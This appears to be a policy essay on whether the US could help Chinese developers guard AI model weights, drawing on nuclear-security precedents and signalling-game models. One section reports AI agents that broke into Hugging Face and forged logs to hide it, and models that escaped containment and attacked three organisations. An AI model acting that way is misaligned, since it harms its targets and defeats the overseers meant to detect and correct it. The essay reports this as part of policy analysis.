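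Bloomberg reported in May that senior AI staff at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not immediately confirm this (Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). If the report is right, an American who invited Chinese security engineers to a workshop outside China would also need the Chinese government's consent.

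Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. At a meeting the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of ordinary open models would file with a regulator. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would normally not publish the most sensitive models. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

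The government took a step in this direction on 16 October, when its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in Announcement No. 48 (2026) and invited comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

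The ministries therefore treat sending weights abroad as riskier than selling a model's answers. They also care who controls the servers. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that companies could get automatic licences in lower-risk cases, such as running a model on their own cloud abroad. Someone who wants to protect weights from theft would reason similarly.

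But the draft would hardly slow open release. Companies would get licences to publish AI technology almost automatically, and the controls would not cover anything already public. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026)). If the final rules resemble the draft, most Chinese weights will probably remain public. Protection would then be needed most for the few models that are closed or unreleased.

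### What Chinese standards cover

Export controls govern what a company chooses to send abroad, but they do not prevent theft by burglars or hackers. China's first AI safety governance framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, listed the theft of a model's parameters as a risk of AI.

A new version followed in September 2025. It warns that open models make it easier for misuse to spread, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly.

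Individual companies' practices are harder to see from outside. In a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Those evaluations mostly measure how a model behaves, so a company that publishes none might still guard its weights well. American advisers would probably have to start by asking each company what it already does, as American engineers did in Russia but could not do in Pakistan.

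### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials almost immediately accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models and said that K3's abilities came from the company's own innovations.

The release dates are evidence against the charge that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use for part of that time because of an American export order. Developers usually take months to train a model of K3's size. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore thought that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". His argument does not rule out distillation from older American models.

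China's government replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and called them "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any. This second defence suggests that the ministry sees distillation as normal business rather than theft.

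Much of the American AI industry opposed a government ban on Chinese models. In an open letter, 179 AI companies asked officials to keep open models available to American developers, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open models but wanted measures against distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". Just Security's article argued that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports, instead of relying on national security powers.

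The US government widened its accusations on 8 September, when three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and that China called the charge groundless.

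Better weight protection would not settle a dispute about distillation. But an American programme would probably have to work with some of the accused companies to cover China's best models. Its supporters would have to explain to Congress why the government should help companies it had just accused of stealing from American ones.

### Chips, models and mutual suspicion

American controls on AI chips have probably slowed Chinese developers more than any other measure, and China wants them loosened. During the May 2026 summit, TechCentral carried a Reuters report that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, the H200. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were still among Xi Jinping's top requests in September. If the US offered security advice but no chips, Xi could respond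 much as Gorbachev did to Reagan.

The United States has also restricted its own models. The June export order to Anthropic applied even to the company's foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A company that has just faced such controls is unlikely to send engineers to advise a Chinese rival without clear permission.

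Anthropic had already set up a programme, Project Glasswing, to help others with computer security after its Mythos model found previously unknown software flaws. Through the project, 150 organisations in 15 countries came to use Mythos to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that the project included no Chinese institutions and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. This resembles the American refusal to share nuclear locks with China, but Mythos, unlike the locks, can help attackers as well as defenders. A company could reasonably refuse to share Mythos and still be willing to explain how it controls access to weights.

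Chinese authorities are suspicious of American software as well. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that they told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that would let the United States monitor them. The authorities would be even more wary of an American program that ran on the same servers as secret Chinese weights.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

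American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent diplomats and political officials. Knight and Singer say the Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and the Chinese wanted to discuss politics and chip controls. Zheng Lefeng, who takes part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, says the change of government in Washington also hindered the talks.

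Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. Neither leader had to give anything up, since both presumably wanted human control anyway.

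Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. The day before their talks, Singer wrote that earlier dialogues had "ended in failure" but this one could be different (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026)). During the summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

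Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. He also said that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and then spread them to the rest of the world. He may have been speaking mainly to Americans who saw any talks as a concession. But Chinese officials could also read the interview, which gave them reason to think that Washington saw shared practices as another way to keep its lead.

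### The Hugging Face break-in and the September talks

In July, about 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, and forged logs to try to hide what they had done. OpenAI had been testing the agents, and its controls failed to contain them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. In each case, the company noticed only days or weeks later.

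Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards treated the request as a hacking attempt and blocked it. The company then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines because Zhipu had published the weights. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later told the UN Security Council about this to argue that open models make companies safer. A closed model with different safeguards might also have worked, so the incident is better evidence that defenders need models that will help them than that those models must be open.

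The break-in made the official talks more urgent. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring attacks by AI systems. They had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They planned to raise distillation and the danger of a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos.

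Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He said afterwards that the two countries had established a regular dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two governments would only have to accept that they shared some vulnerabilities, and would not need to trust each other first. Such a system helps only if the other side answers, and in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

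When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent had said that the next meeting of the dialogue might take place in two months. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could easily set up a notification system, but that it was uncertain whether they would use it effectively. He expected the competition to change little because companies in both countries would keep seeking an advantage.

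### Whether weight protection was on the agenda

These accounts of the talks include no American offer to help Chinese developers protect their weights and no Chinese request for such help. Neither government published a full agenda, so officials may have discussed it privately.

Bessent's protocol came closest. If its aim is to keep non-state actors from obtaining the models, protecting weights is an obvious way to do it. But Bessent did not say which practices he meant, and Reuters described the aim more loosely, as keeping such groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Developers can also do that by screening customers and blocking dangerous requests.

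Read literally, the protocol would also conflict with China's policy on open models. Terrorists can download open weights without having to steal them. Washington could ask Beijing to stop publishing its most dangerous models, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise against this because China would see the request as an attempt to hold back its companies. Unless China stops publishing those models, a protocol on theft would protect only the weights that Chinese companies already keep secret.

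The proposed notification system could eventually cover theft. If criminals stole a model that was good at hacking, the other country would want to know quickly so that it could prepare. A warning would come after the theft, though, and a government might be reluctant to admit that one of its leading companies had lost a model.

### American proposals for sharing and for going on the offensive

Knight and Singer want the United States and China to share best practices for testing AI models and building safeguards. They argue, in part, that weak Chinese safeguards endanger everyone. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used common tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American models. Knight and Singer cite the American scientists who told the Soviet Union about ways to prevent unauthorised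 use of nuclear weapons.

They would share how to run a test but not the specific tactics or results. They would also discuss tools that operate outside a model, such as content filters, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings. They do not propose sharing weight protection, but much of it would meet their own criterion, since a two-person rule or a limit on outgoing data also operates outside the model.

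MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, come a little closer. Their list of subjects includes techniques that keep models "within safe environments and harden attack surfaces". They want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining or discussing export controls. They take the approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" (Sheehan 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). Each country would adopt safety measures for its own reasons and tell the other about them. Weight protection suits this arrangement because a developer benefits from guarding its weights whether or not its rivals do the same.

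Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a more ambitious dialogue in which the two governments would agree on red lines, including one on model theft. That red line would presumably be a promise by each government not to steal the other country's models. Such a promise differs from helping the other country guard its models, and is harder to verify because spies hide what they steal. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too much to expect before the two sides have built some trust.

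Loke and Casper would start with open models. Researchers in either country can download and test them, so neither government has to rely on the other's account of how a model behaves. Cooperation on open models is therefore easier than on closed ones, but it leaves out the models whose weights need protecting.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite position. It argues that the most durable way to reduce the risks of Chinese models is to "go on offense against China's AI developers". It accuses those developers of smuggling American-designed chips, using data centres abroad to get round export controls and distilling American models. It also warns that the Chinese military's use of these developers' models threatens Americans. On this view, the United States should weaken these companies,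 so helping them with anything would make little sense.

But people who want a large American lead can still accept cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls and says they would not prevent cooperation on AI safety. Whether the same is true of cooperation on weight protection depends on how the United States pursues that lead. Tighter chip controls would work just as well if Chinese weights were secure, but sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep possible, would become harder.

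### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

When China's commerce ministry announced the draft export controls in October, it gave a reason close to Bessent's. Its spokesperson warned of harm to China and to "common security" if non-state actors obtained AI technology for generating malicious code. The spokesperson also called for talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it, on the basis of mutual respect and equality. Both governments have now said publicly that they want to keep some AI technology away from the same kinds of people, though the ministry has an obvious interest in presenting trade restrictions as a contribution to world safety.

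In the essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, two Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University set out their conditions for cooperation. Kyle Chan's opening essay proposes exchanging information about people who try to misuse AI, and setting common safety guidelines so that malicious users cannot simply switch to whichever country's models have fewer safeguards. Qi Haotian broadly agrees and writes that preventing such misuse is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". He wants cooperation to start with small, well-defined projects and not to limit the spread of AI in general.

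Zheng compares the problem with nuclear proliferation. He writes that controls on nuclear material and technology, national laws and a shared view that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable kept nuclear weapons from non-state actors. He does not think this system would work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, but he thinks the two countries should still try to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors without restraining each other's development. Help with weight protection would fit that aim, though neither he nor Qi asks for it.

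Both scholars worry about policies that deny technology to other countries, and China's partners share this concern. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council that September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Washington would have to present weight protection carefully to avoid this objection, especially if it also asked China to publish fewer models.

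The nuclear precedent is at least familiar in China. In November 2025 the state-owned newspaper China Daily published an article that recommended cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear material as a model for work on AI safety. The article placed this cooperation in the Cold War, although most of it came later, when Russia was short of money. By contrast, China in 2026 has rich technology companies and a government that can pay for its own security.

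## What the nuclear cases share and where model weights differ

In the nuclear cases, the United States usually gave less than the other side wanted. As far as is publicly known, it never gave any of these countries a device that fits inside a warhead.

| Recipient | What it asked for | What it got | What each side feared | How cooperation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Nothing, as far as historians know | A general account of coded locks and the two-man rule | Americans: teaching an enemy to defeat the locks. Soviets: losing control of their own weapons | There was no programme to end |
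| France, from 1970 | Better missiles and advice on warheads | Limited missile help, safety talks and negative guidance | Americans: exposing designs and angering Congress. French: false starts and dependence | It continued, under a formal agreement from 1985 |
| Soviet Union, 1985–86 | Limits on testing missile defences | An offer to share them | Americans: Soviet countermeasures. Soviets: a first strike from behind a shield | Gorbachev never accepted |
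| Russia, 1992–2014 | Help with moving and dismantling warheads | Equipment, training, contracts and joint work on monitoring | Americans: theft of weapons and material. Russians: spying | The warhead agreement lapsed in 2005, and Russia ended nearly all the rest in 2014 |
| China, 1990s | Older coded locks | Workshops and a demonstration vault | Americans: weaker security for their own locks. Chinese: exposure of weapons secrets | It stopped in 1999 after the Cox Report |
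| Pakistan, from 2001 | The concept of coded locks | Fences, detectors, helicopters and training | Americans: readier weapons and a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistanis: hidden switches and seizure | Neither side announced an end |

Politics did most to end the work with Russia and China. Nobody has shown that either country misused what the Americans taught.

### Benefits against costs

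The American political scientists Steven Miller and Peter Feaver developed the older explanation of this record in the 1990s, and it focuses on the giver's motives. A government helps if it expects a safer foreign arsenal to outweigh the drawbacks, mainly the risk of encouraging other countries to build bombs and the political trouble at home and with allies.

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, modelled the American choice between condemning a new nuclear state, attacking it and assisting it. In their models, the right choice depends on whether Washington is purist or pragmatic about proliferation, on the new state's size, friendliness and appetite for risk, and on how far its weapons programme has progressed, from not yet having a weapon to full deployment. They model dealings with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure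 what kind of opponent it faces. North Korea wants even an aggressive American government to hold back from attacking, and Washington wants even a bold North Korean government to hold back from deploying.

In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), American military officers on a fellowship at Harvard, turned this kind of reasoning into a checklist. It asked officials to compare the intent, consequences and precedent of any proposed help with the limits set by politics, policy, funding, law and treaties. They predicted that an unfriendly recipient would suspect the United States of seeking enough control to stop the recipient from using its own weapons, which is close to what Pakistanis later feared. They also wrote that the argument "consistently comes up in favor of assistance", which was too optimistic, since American officials had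 turned down China's requests for locks.

The biggest drawback in this account barely applies to model weights. No company will train a leading model to qualify for American security advice, and no treaty divides the world into states that may have such models and states that may not. The remaining drawbacks are that sharing protection helps a rival and that the rival may take more risks once it feels secure.

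### Whether sharing is feasible

Motives explain the Chinese case less well. At least some American officials thought China's request for locks was sincere and worth debating, but Washington still refused. Jeffrey Ding argues that a government must also be able to share the technology without revealing too much. An early coded lock was simple enough to describe in a speech, but a recipient would need tacit knowledge to copy a later one. To pass on that knowledge, engineers from the two countries have to work together, and each side has to trust the other not to seek out secrets. Ding thinks this trust comes from earlier technical work.

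He compares four American decisions on sharing nuclear security technology, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. On his reading, Washington had good reasons to help in all four cases, so it would have shared every time if motives alone had decided it. The Soviet case involved a simple device, while the other three involved complex technology. Of those three countries, only Russia had a strong record of joint work with American laboratories. Russia and China are the closest comparison, because the same laboratories dealt with both in the same decade.

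Four cases are too few to rule out many explanations, though. The Soviet Union and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons, many of which could reach the United States. China had fewer than two dozen long-range missiles, and Pakistan had none that could reach the United States. Washington had far more to gain from securing Soviet and Russian weapons, so the older explanation also fits the pattern.

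The outcomes also differed less than a yes or no suggests. Russia got monitors, seals and fences but no American locks, and China and Pakistan got smaller amounts of similar help. The help Russia got differed from China's mostly in scale, depth and duration.

Russia's circumstances were unusual. After the Soviet collapse, its guards and scientists were short of pay, its government was open to foreign visitors, and Americans feared what might go missing. Those conditions would have encouraged cooperation even between strangers, and they helped create the relationships that Ding credits. He has a good reply, which is that scientists on both sides had already met through the joint nuclear tests of 1988. When Russian specialists asked for help with warheads in 1992, the US government did not respond, and the laboratories took up the request instead.

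Bucknall and colleagues think sharing was possible in the Soviet case of the 1960s because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, while RAND credits a history of contact between experts. Bucknall and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, because the main disclosure was a public speech, which listeners could understand without knowing the speaker.

China is the hardest case for Ding's argument. Relations between the scientists were weak partly because a committee in Washington kept them weak, so politics was limiting cooperation well before the Cox Report. Some relationships survived the break, and Brandt and Hecker describe their later work with Chinese nuclear experts as building on long bilateral ties. But the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchanges, and NTI reports that official work on civilian nuclear security also stalled, despite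 the joint centre outside Beijing.

Ding's theory therefore seems better at explaining how much two countries could share than how much their governments will allow. For weight protection, it suggests that Americans could pass on a two-person rule without any relationship, but that help with encrypted chips would need years of joint work first. Some of the groundwork exists. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner in AI safety since 2017. But most of those researchers do not guard weights, and writing a paper together requires much less trust than discussing vulnerabilities in each other's computers.

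### Who the thief would be

American fences in Russia were meant to stop smugglers and disloyal staff. The United States had plenty of plutonium and did not want to steal any from Russia, so it lost nothing when Russian stores became harder to rob. Pakistan was the exception because it feared an American raid, and it kept the Americans away from its weapons.

Model weights resemble warhead designs more than they resemble plutonium. A country with good designs can still learn from a rival's, and suspicion that China had stolen designs ended the laboratory exchanges. There is one small precedent for rivals protecting this kind of information together. The 1994 agreement with Russia provided for advice on what to publish about warhead design.

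American suspicion of China is long-standing. Lohn lists attacks on the American government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and on technology companies in 2009. He remembers hoping, around the time of a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, that China might give up hacking for commercial gain, but says he now hears less optimism. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, through millions of requests to American models. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The allegation makes suspects of several companies that might receive the help, though it concerns distillation rather than the theft of weights.

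Chinese officials are suspicious too. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

This difference weakens the case for sharing more than any other. Each government would be helping to keep out its own spies, and each would wonder what the other's advisers were learning. The problem matters less for help aimed only at criminals, against whom rivals sometimes cooperate. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. And if Chinese spies did steal an American model, it would then be only as safe as the Chinese computers that held it, which gives the United States a reason,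 though an uncomfortable one, to want those computers secure.

### Copies that leave nothing missing

An inventory can reveal a uranium theft because some of the uranium is missing. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and the developer has to detect the act of copying. Much of what the Americans taught Russia about measuring and accounting for nuclear material is therefore of no use for protecting weights, but their methods for controlling access still apply.

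A leak of weights is also harder to contain than a theft of nuclear material. Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who carried uranium home from a Russian institute, would have needed roughly seventeen times as much for a bomb, and the police recovered what he took. Someone who copies a whole model needs to succeed only once and can supply any number of buyers. Police who seize one copy cannot tell how many others exist. Gekker and colleagues add that a user who tricks a model with clever prompts gets bad behaviour only temporarily, whereas a thief can remove the model's restraints permanently.

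For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, this strengthens the case for sharing weight protection, because a leak from either country would endanger both and neither could reverse it. The help would also have to come early, because protecting a model does no good once its weights have leaked. In Russia, American engineers could still do a lot of good after the first thefts because most of the nuclear material was still there.

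The case for sharing protection with rivals is weaker for models that are valuable but not dangerous, because a stolen model may be ordinary within a year, while highly enriched uranium does not go out of date.

### Private owners

In every nuclear case, governments owned the weapons and material and could decide what their laboratories shared. The best American knowledge of weight protection, however, is held by companies that compete with one another and with the Chinese developers who would receive it. Lohn points out that many of these companies are young, have little experience of sophisticated espionage and make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

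AI developers' staff are used to more freedom than weapons scientists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes government-style vetting that can include questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and a requirement to get permission to attend conferences abroad. It predicts that such rules would hurt recruitment and slow research. Few other employers need the experience of a guard at a plutonium store, but an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can probably find another job within weeks.

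Washington also has few rules of its own to share. Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe before his officials recommended them to Moscow. In April 2026, by contrast, Lohn told Congress's commission that the few state laws on AI security, in California and New York, set only general requirements. He wanted specific federal standards or, failing that, directives like those the government already issues for pipelines and railways.

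This weakens the case for a government programme on the Russian model. But private ownership also removes a problem the Americans had in Russia, where they had to pay for much of the work and then worry about whether it would last. A developer that sells access to its model has its own reasons to guard the weights and usually the money to do so. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies in rival countries routinely cooperate when they need each other's parts or want their products to work together. If export controls allow it, a Chinese company might accept a security product from a supplier more readily than advice from a foreign government.

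### Weights that anyone can download

Many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, whereas no nuclear power has ever made its plutonium freely available. For those models, weight protection stops mattering on the day of release, which weakens the case for sharing it.

The situation could change. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. The export rules its ministries proposed in October fall far short of that, but if Beijing did impose such a requirement, Chinese developers would have much more to guard, and the newly closed models would be the ones whose theft mattered most.

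For open models, the two countries would do better to work on safeguards that survive modification. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of these models an unsolved technical problem, because anyone who downloads one can change it without the developer's knowledge, and they think joint work would help. Such safeguards would protect people in both countries from the same misuse, and neither country would have to describe how it guards its secret weights.

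### How much Chinese developers still have to learn

Hecker writes that when nuclear cooperation began, the United States was pre-eminent and China was a latecomer eager to learn. American engineers had learned partly from accidents. Frketic and colleagues describe a plane crash in North Carolina in which five of the six devices needed for a nuclear detonation went off. They argue that American help could spare new nuclear states a dangerous "adolescence".

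American AI companies are still learning to protect their own model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* put them below RAND's third security level in 2025, and a later estimate put the leaders at roughly that level. Chinese developers' models are only about half a year behind, and those developers can read the published standards. American advisers could tell them about some mistakes worth learning from, but probably could not offer decades of superior practice.

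This makes sharing both less valuable and less risky. If Chinese engineers would soon work out a method themselves, the United States gains little by withholding it. RAND's point that even a few months' lead may matter is about techniques that make models more capable, and most ways of guarding a file don't affect what a model can do.

But a developer can be good at building models without being good at protecting them, as American companies have shown. And if criminals are likely to try to steal a Chinese developer's weights this year, it doesn't help much that the developer would have improved its security enough by itself next year.

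### Common chips and software

Soviet and American engineers designed their warheads separately, so knowing how to secure one side's warheads was of limited help in attacking the other's. American and Chinese AI developers have much more in common. Both use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled into China, and many of the same free software tools. A Chinese engineer who learns how an American company protects such a system may also learn where to look for its weak points, and so may an American who advises a Chinese company.

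Lohn explains that publishing a patch can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then break into systems that have not installed it. AI is shortening the time this takes. Suppose that attackers need two days, an American developer installs the patch in one day, and a Chinese developer takes ten. The American developer is protected in time, but the Chinese developer is exposed to attack for eight days.

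A flaw in software that both countries use endangers both until everyone has fixed it, so they have reason to coordinate repairs. Shared technology therefore strengthens the case for sharing flaws through the software's maker, but weakens the case for sharing how a particular company has set up its defences. People who find flaws typically give the maker 90 days' notice before they publish. Lohn suggests adjusting that period when AI finds many flaws at once, and asking the finders to do more of the work of writing and testing patches.

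Rivals would find it hard to keep a flaw secret between them during those 90 days. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. An American who privately warns a Chinese company may therefore also inform the Chinese government while American companies are still exposed to the same flaw.

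## Would an offer show that weight protection aims at theft, not dominance?

Supporters of an American offer hope it would convince Chinese officials that the United States guards its weights to prevent theft, and is not building a lead to use against China later. The offer would probably be weak evidence of this, because Washington could make the easiest versions of it whatever its aims were, and even a well-meaning American government might refuse to make the more convincing ones.

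### How an act can reveal a state's aims

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but deterrence can make an insecure state more afraid and more dangerous, so a government needs to know which kind it faces. It can't find out by asking, because a greedy state will also claim to be protecting itself.

An act can be more convincing than a statement. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a signal is believable to the extent that a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, even if an honest sender would lose nothing. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

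Robert Jervis thought that states could also recognise each other's peaceful aims by their choice of defensive weapons. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful because, if defence is easier than attack, every state, even a greedy one, will want defensive weapons. A peaceful state then has to make a large concession to stand out, which often leaves it more vulnerable. Weight protection has the same problem, since any developer with valuable weights wants to guard them, whatever its government plans to do with the model.

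The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large a concession should be in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe and test his model. In the model, two states choose whether to cooperate on one matter and then on another, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. In each round, both get 0 if neither cooperates, and a state that cooperates alone loses 1. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperating partner, and these two payoffs are reversed for a hostile state.

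Suppose each state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is benign, and let *a* be the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's.

- Pretending to be benign in the first round costs a hostile state *a*, whatever its partner does. In return it has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting a trusting partner for 2 in the second round, which is worth 0.6 on average. So it pretends if *a* is below 0.6.
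- A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains *a* if its partner is benign and loses *a* if its partner is hostile, an average loss of 0.4*a*. It can also expect 0.6 from the second round, so it will take the risk if *a* is below 1.5.

If *a* is between 0.6 and 1.5, only benign states cooperate in the first round, and they can then trust each other in the second. Kydd showed that such a range exists no matter how little the states trust each other at first, but the stakes must be smaller when there is less trust.

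Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play this game for money. Cooperating in the first round was a more reliable sign of a benign player when that round was worth more. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much as the second. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but even at the best stakes only a little over 40 per cent of them went on to cooperate in the second round. Pairs who started with a one-in-three chance of a benign partner failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes, and many players lost money by being too suspicious.

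Officials may reason more carefully than students. But American and Chinese officials start with little trust, so a well-designed offer would probably persuade them less than the theory predicts.

### An illustrative model of the offer

The same reasoning applies to an offer to protect weights. The numbers below are invented, only to show what the result depends on. China does not know whether the United States is a theft-averse state, which mainly wants to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, or a dominance-seeking one. Protection strong enough to stop every thief would also shut out American spies. A dominance-seeking state would mind this more, because it wants to copy Chinese advances and perhaps sabotage Chinese models in a crisis.

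| Effect of helping China | Theft-averse state | Dominance-seeking state |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties cannot steal Chinese weights | +4 | +4 |
| American know-how leaks | −1 | −1 |
| The United States loses its own access to Chinese weights | −1 | −5 |
| Total | +2 | −2 |

With these numbers, only a theft-averse state makes the offer, so China can be sure that a United States that makes it is theft-averse. But suppose Chinese weights are worth little to the United States, so that losing access to them is a loss of 0.2 for a theft-averse state and 0.5 for a dominance-seeking one. The totals become 2.8 and 2.5, so both kinds of state make the offer and China learns nothing from it.

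The second version is probably closer to the situation in 2026, because Chinese models trail the American leaders and anyone can download many of them. Access would be most valuable for closed or unreleased models.

China would learn more from an offer of help at RAND's fourth or fifth security level than from one at the third. Third-level measures would not keep out the best state hackers, so neither kind of state would lose its access and both totals would be 3.

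Even in the first version, a dominance-seeking state might bluff, because being trusted is itself valuable. If a reassured China would stop preparing to sabotage American data centres, a dominance-seeking state that valued this at more than 2 would make the offer despite its losses. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and see bluffing as a central difficulty. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it can go on to dominate its rivals.

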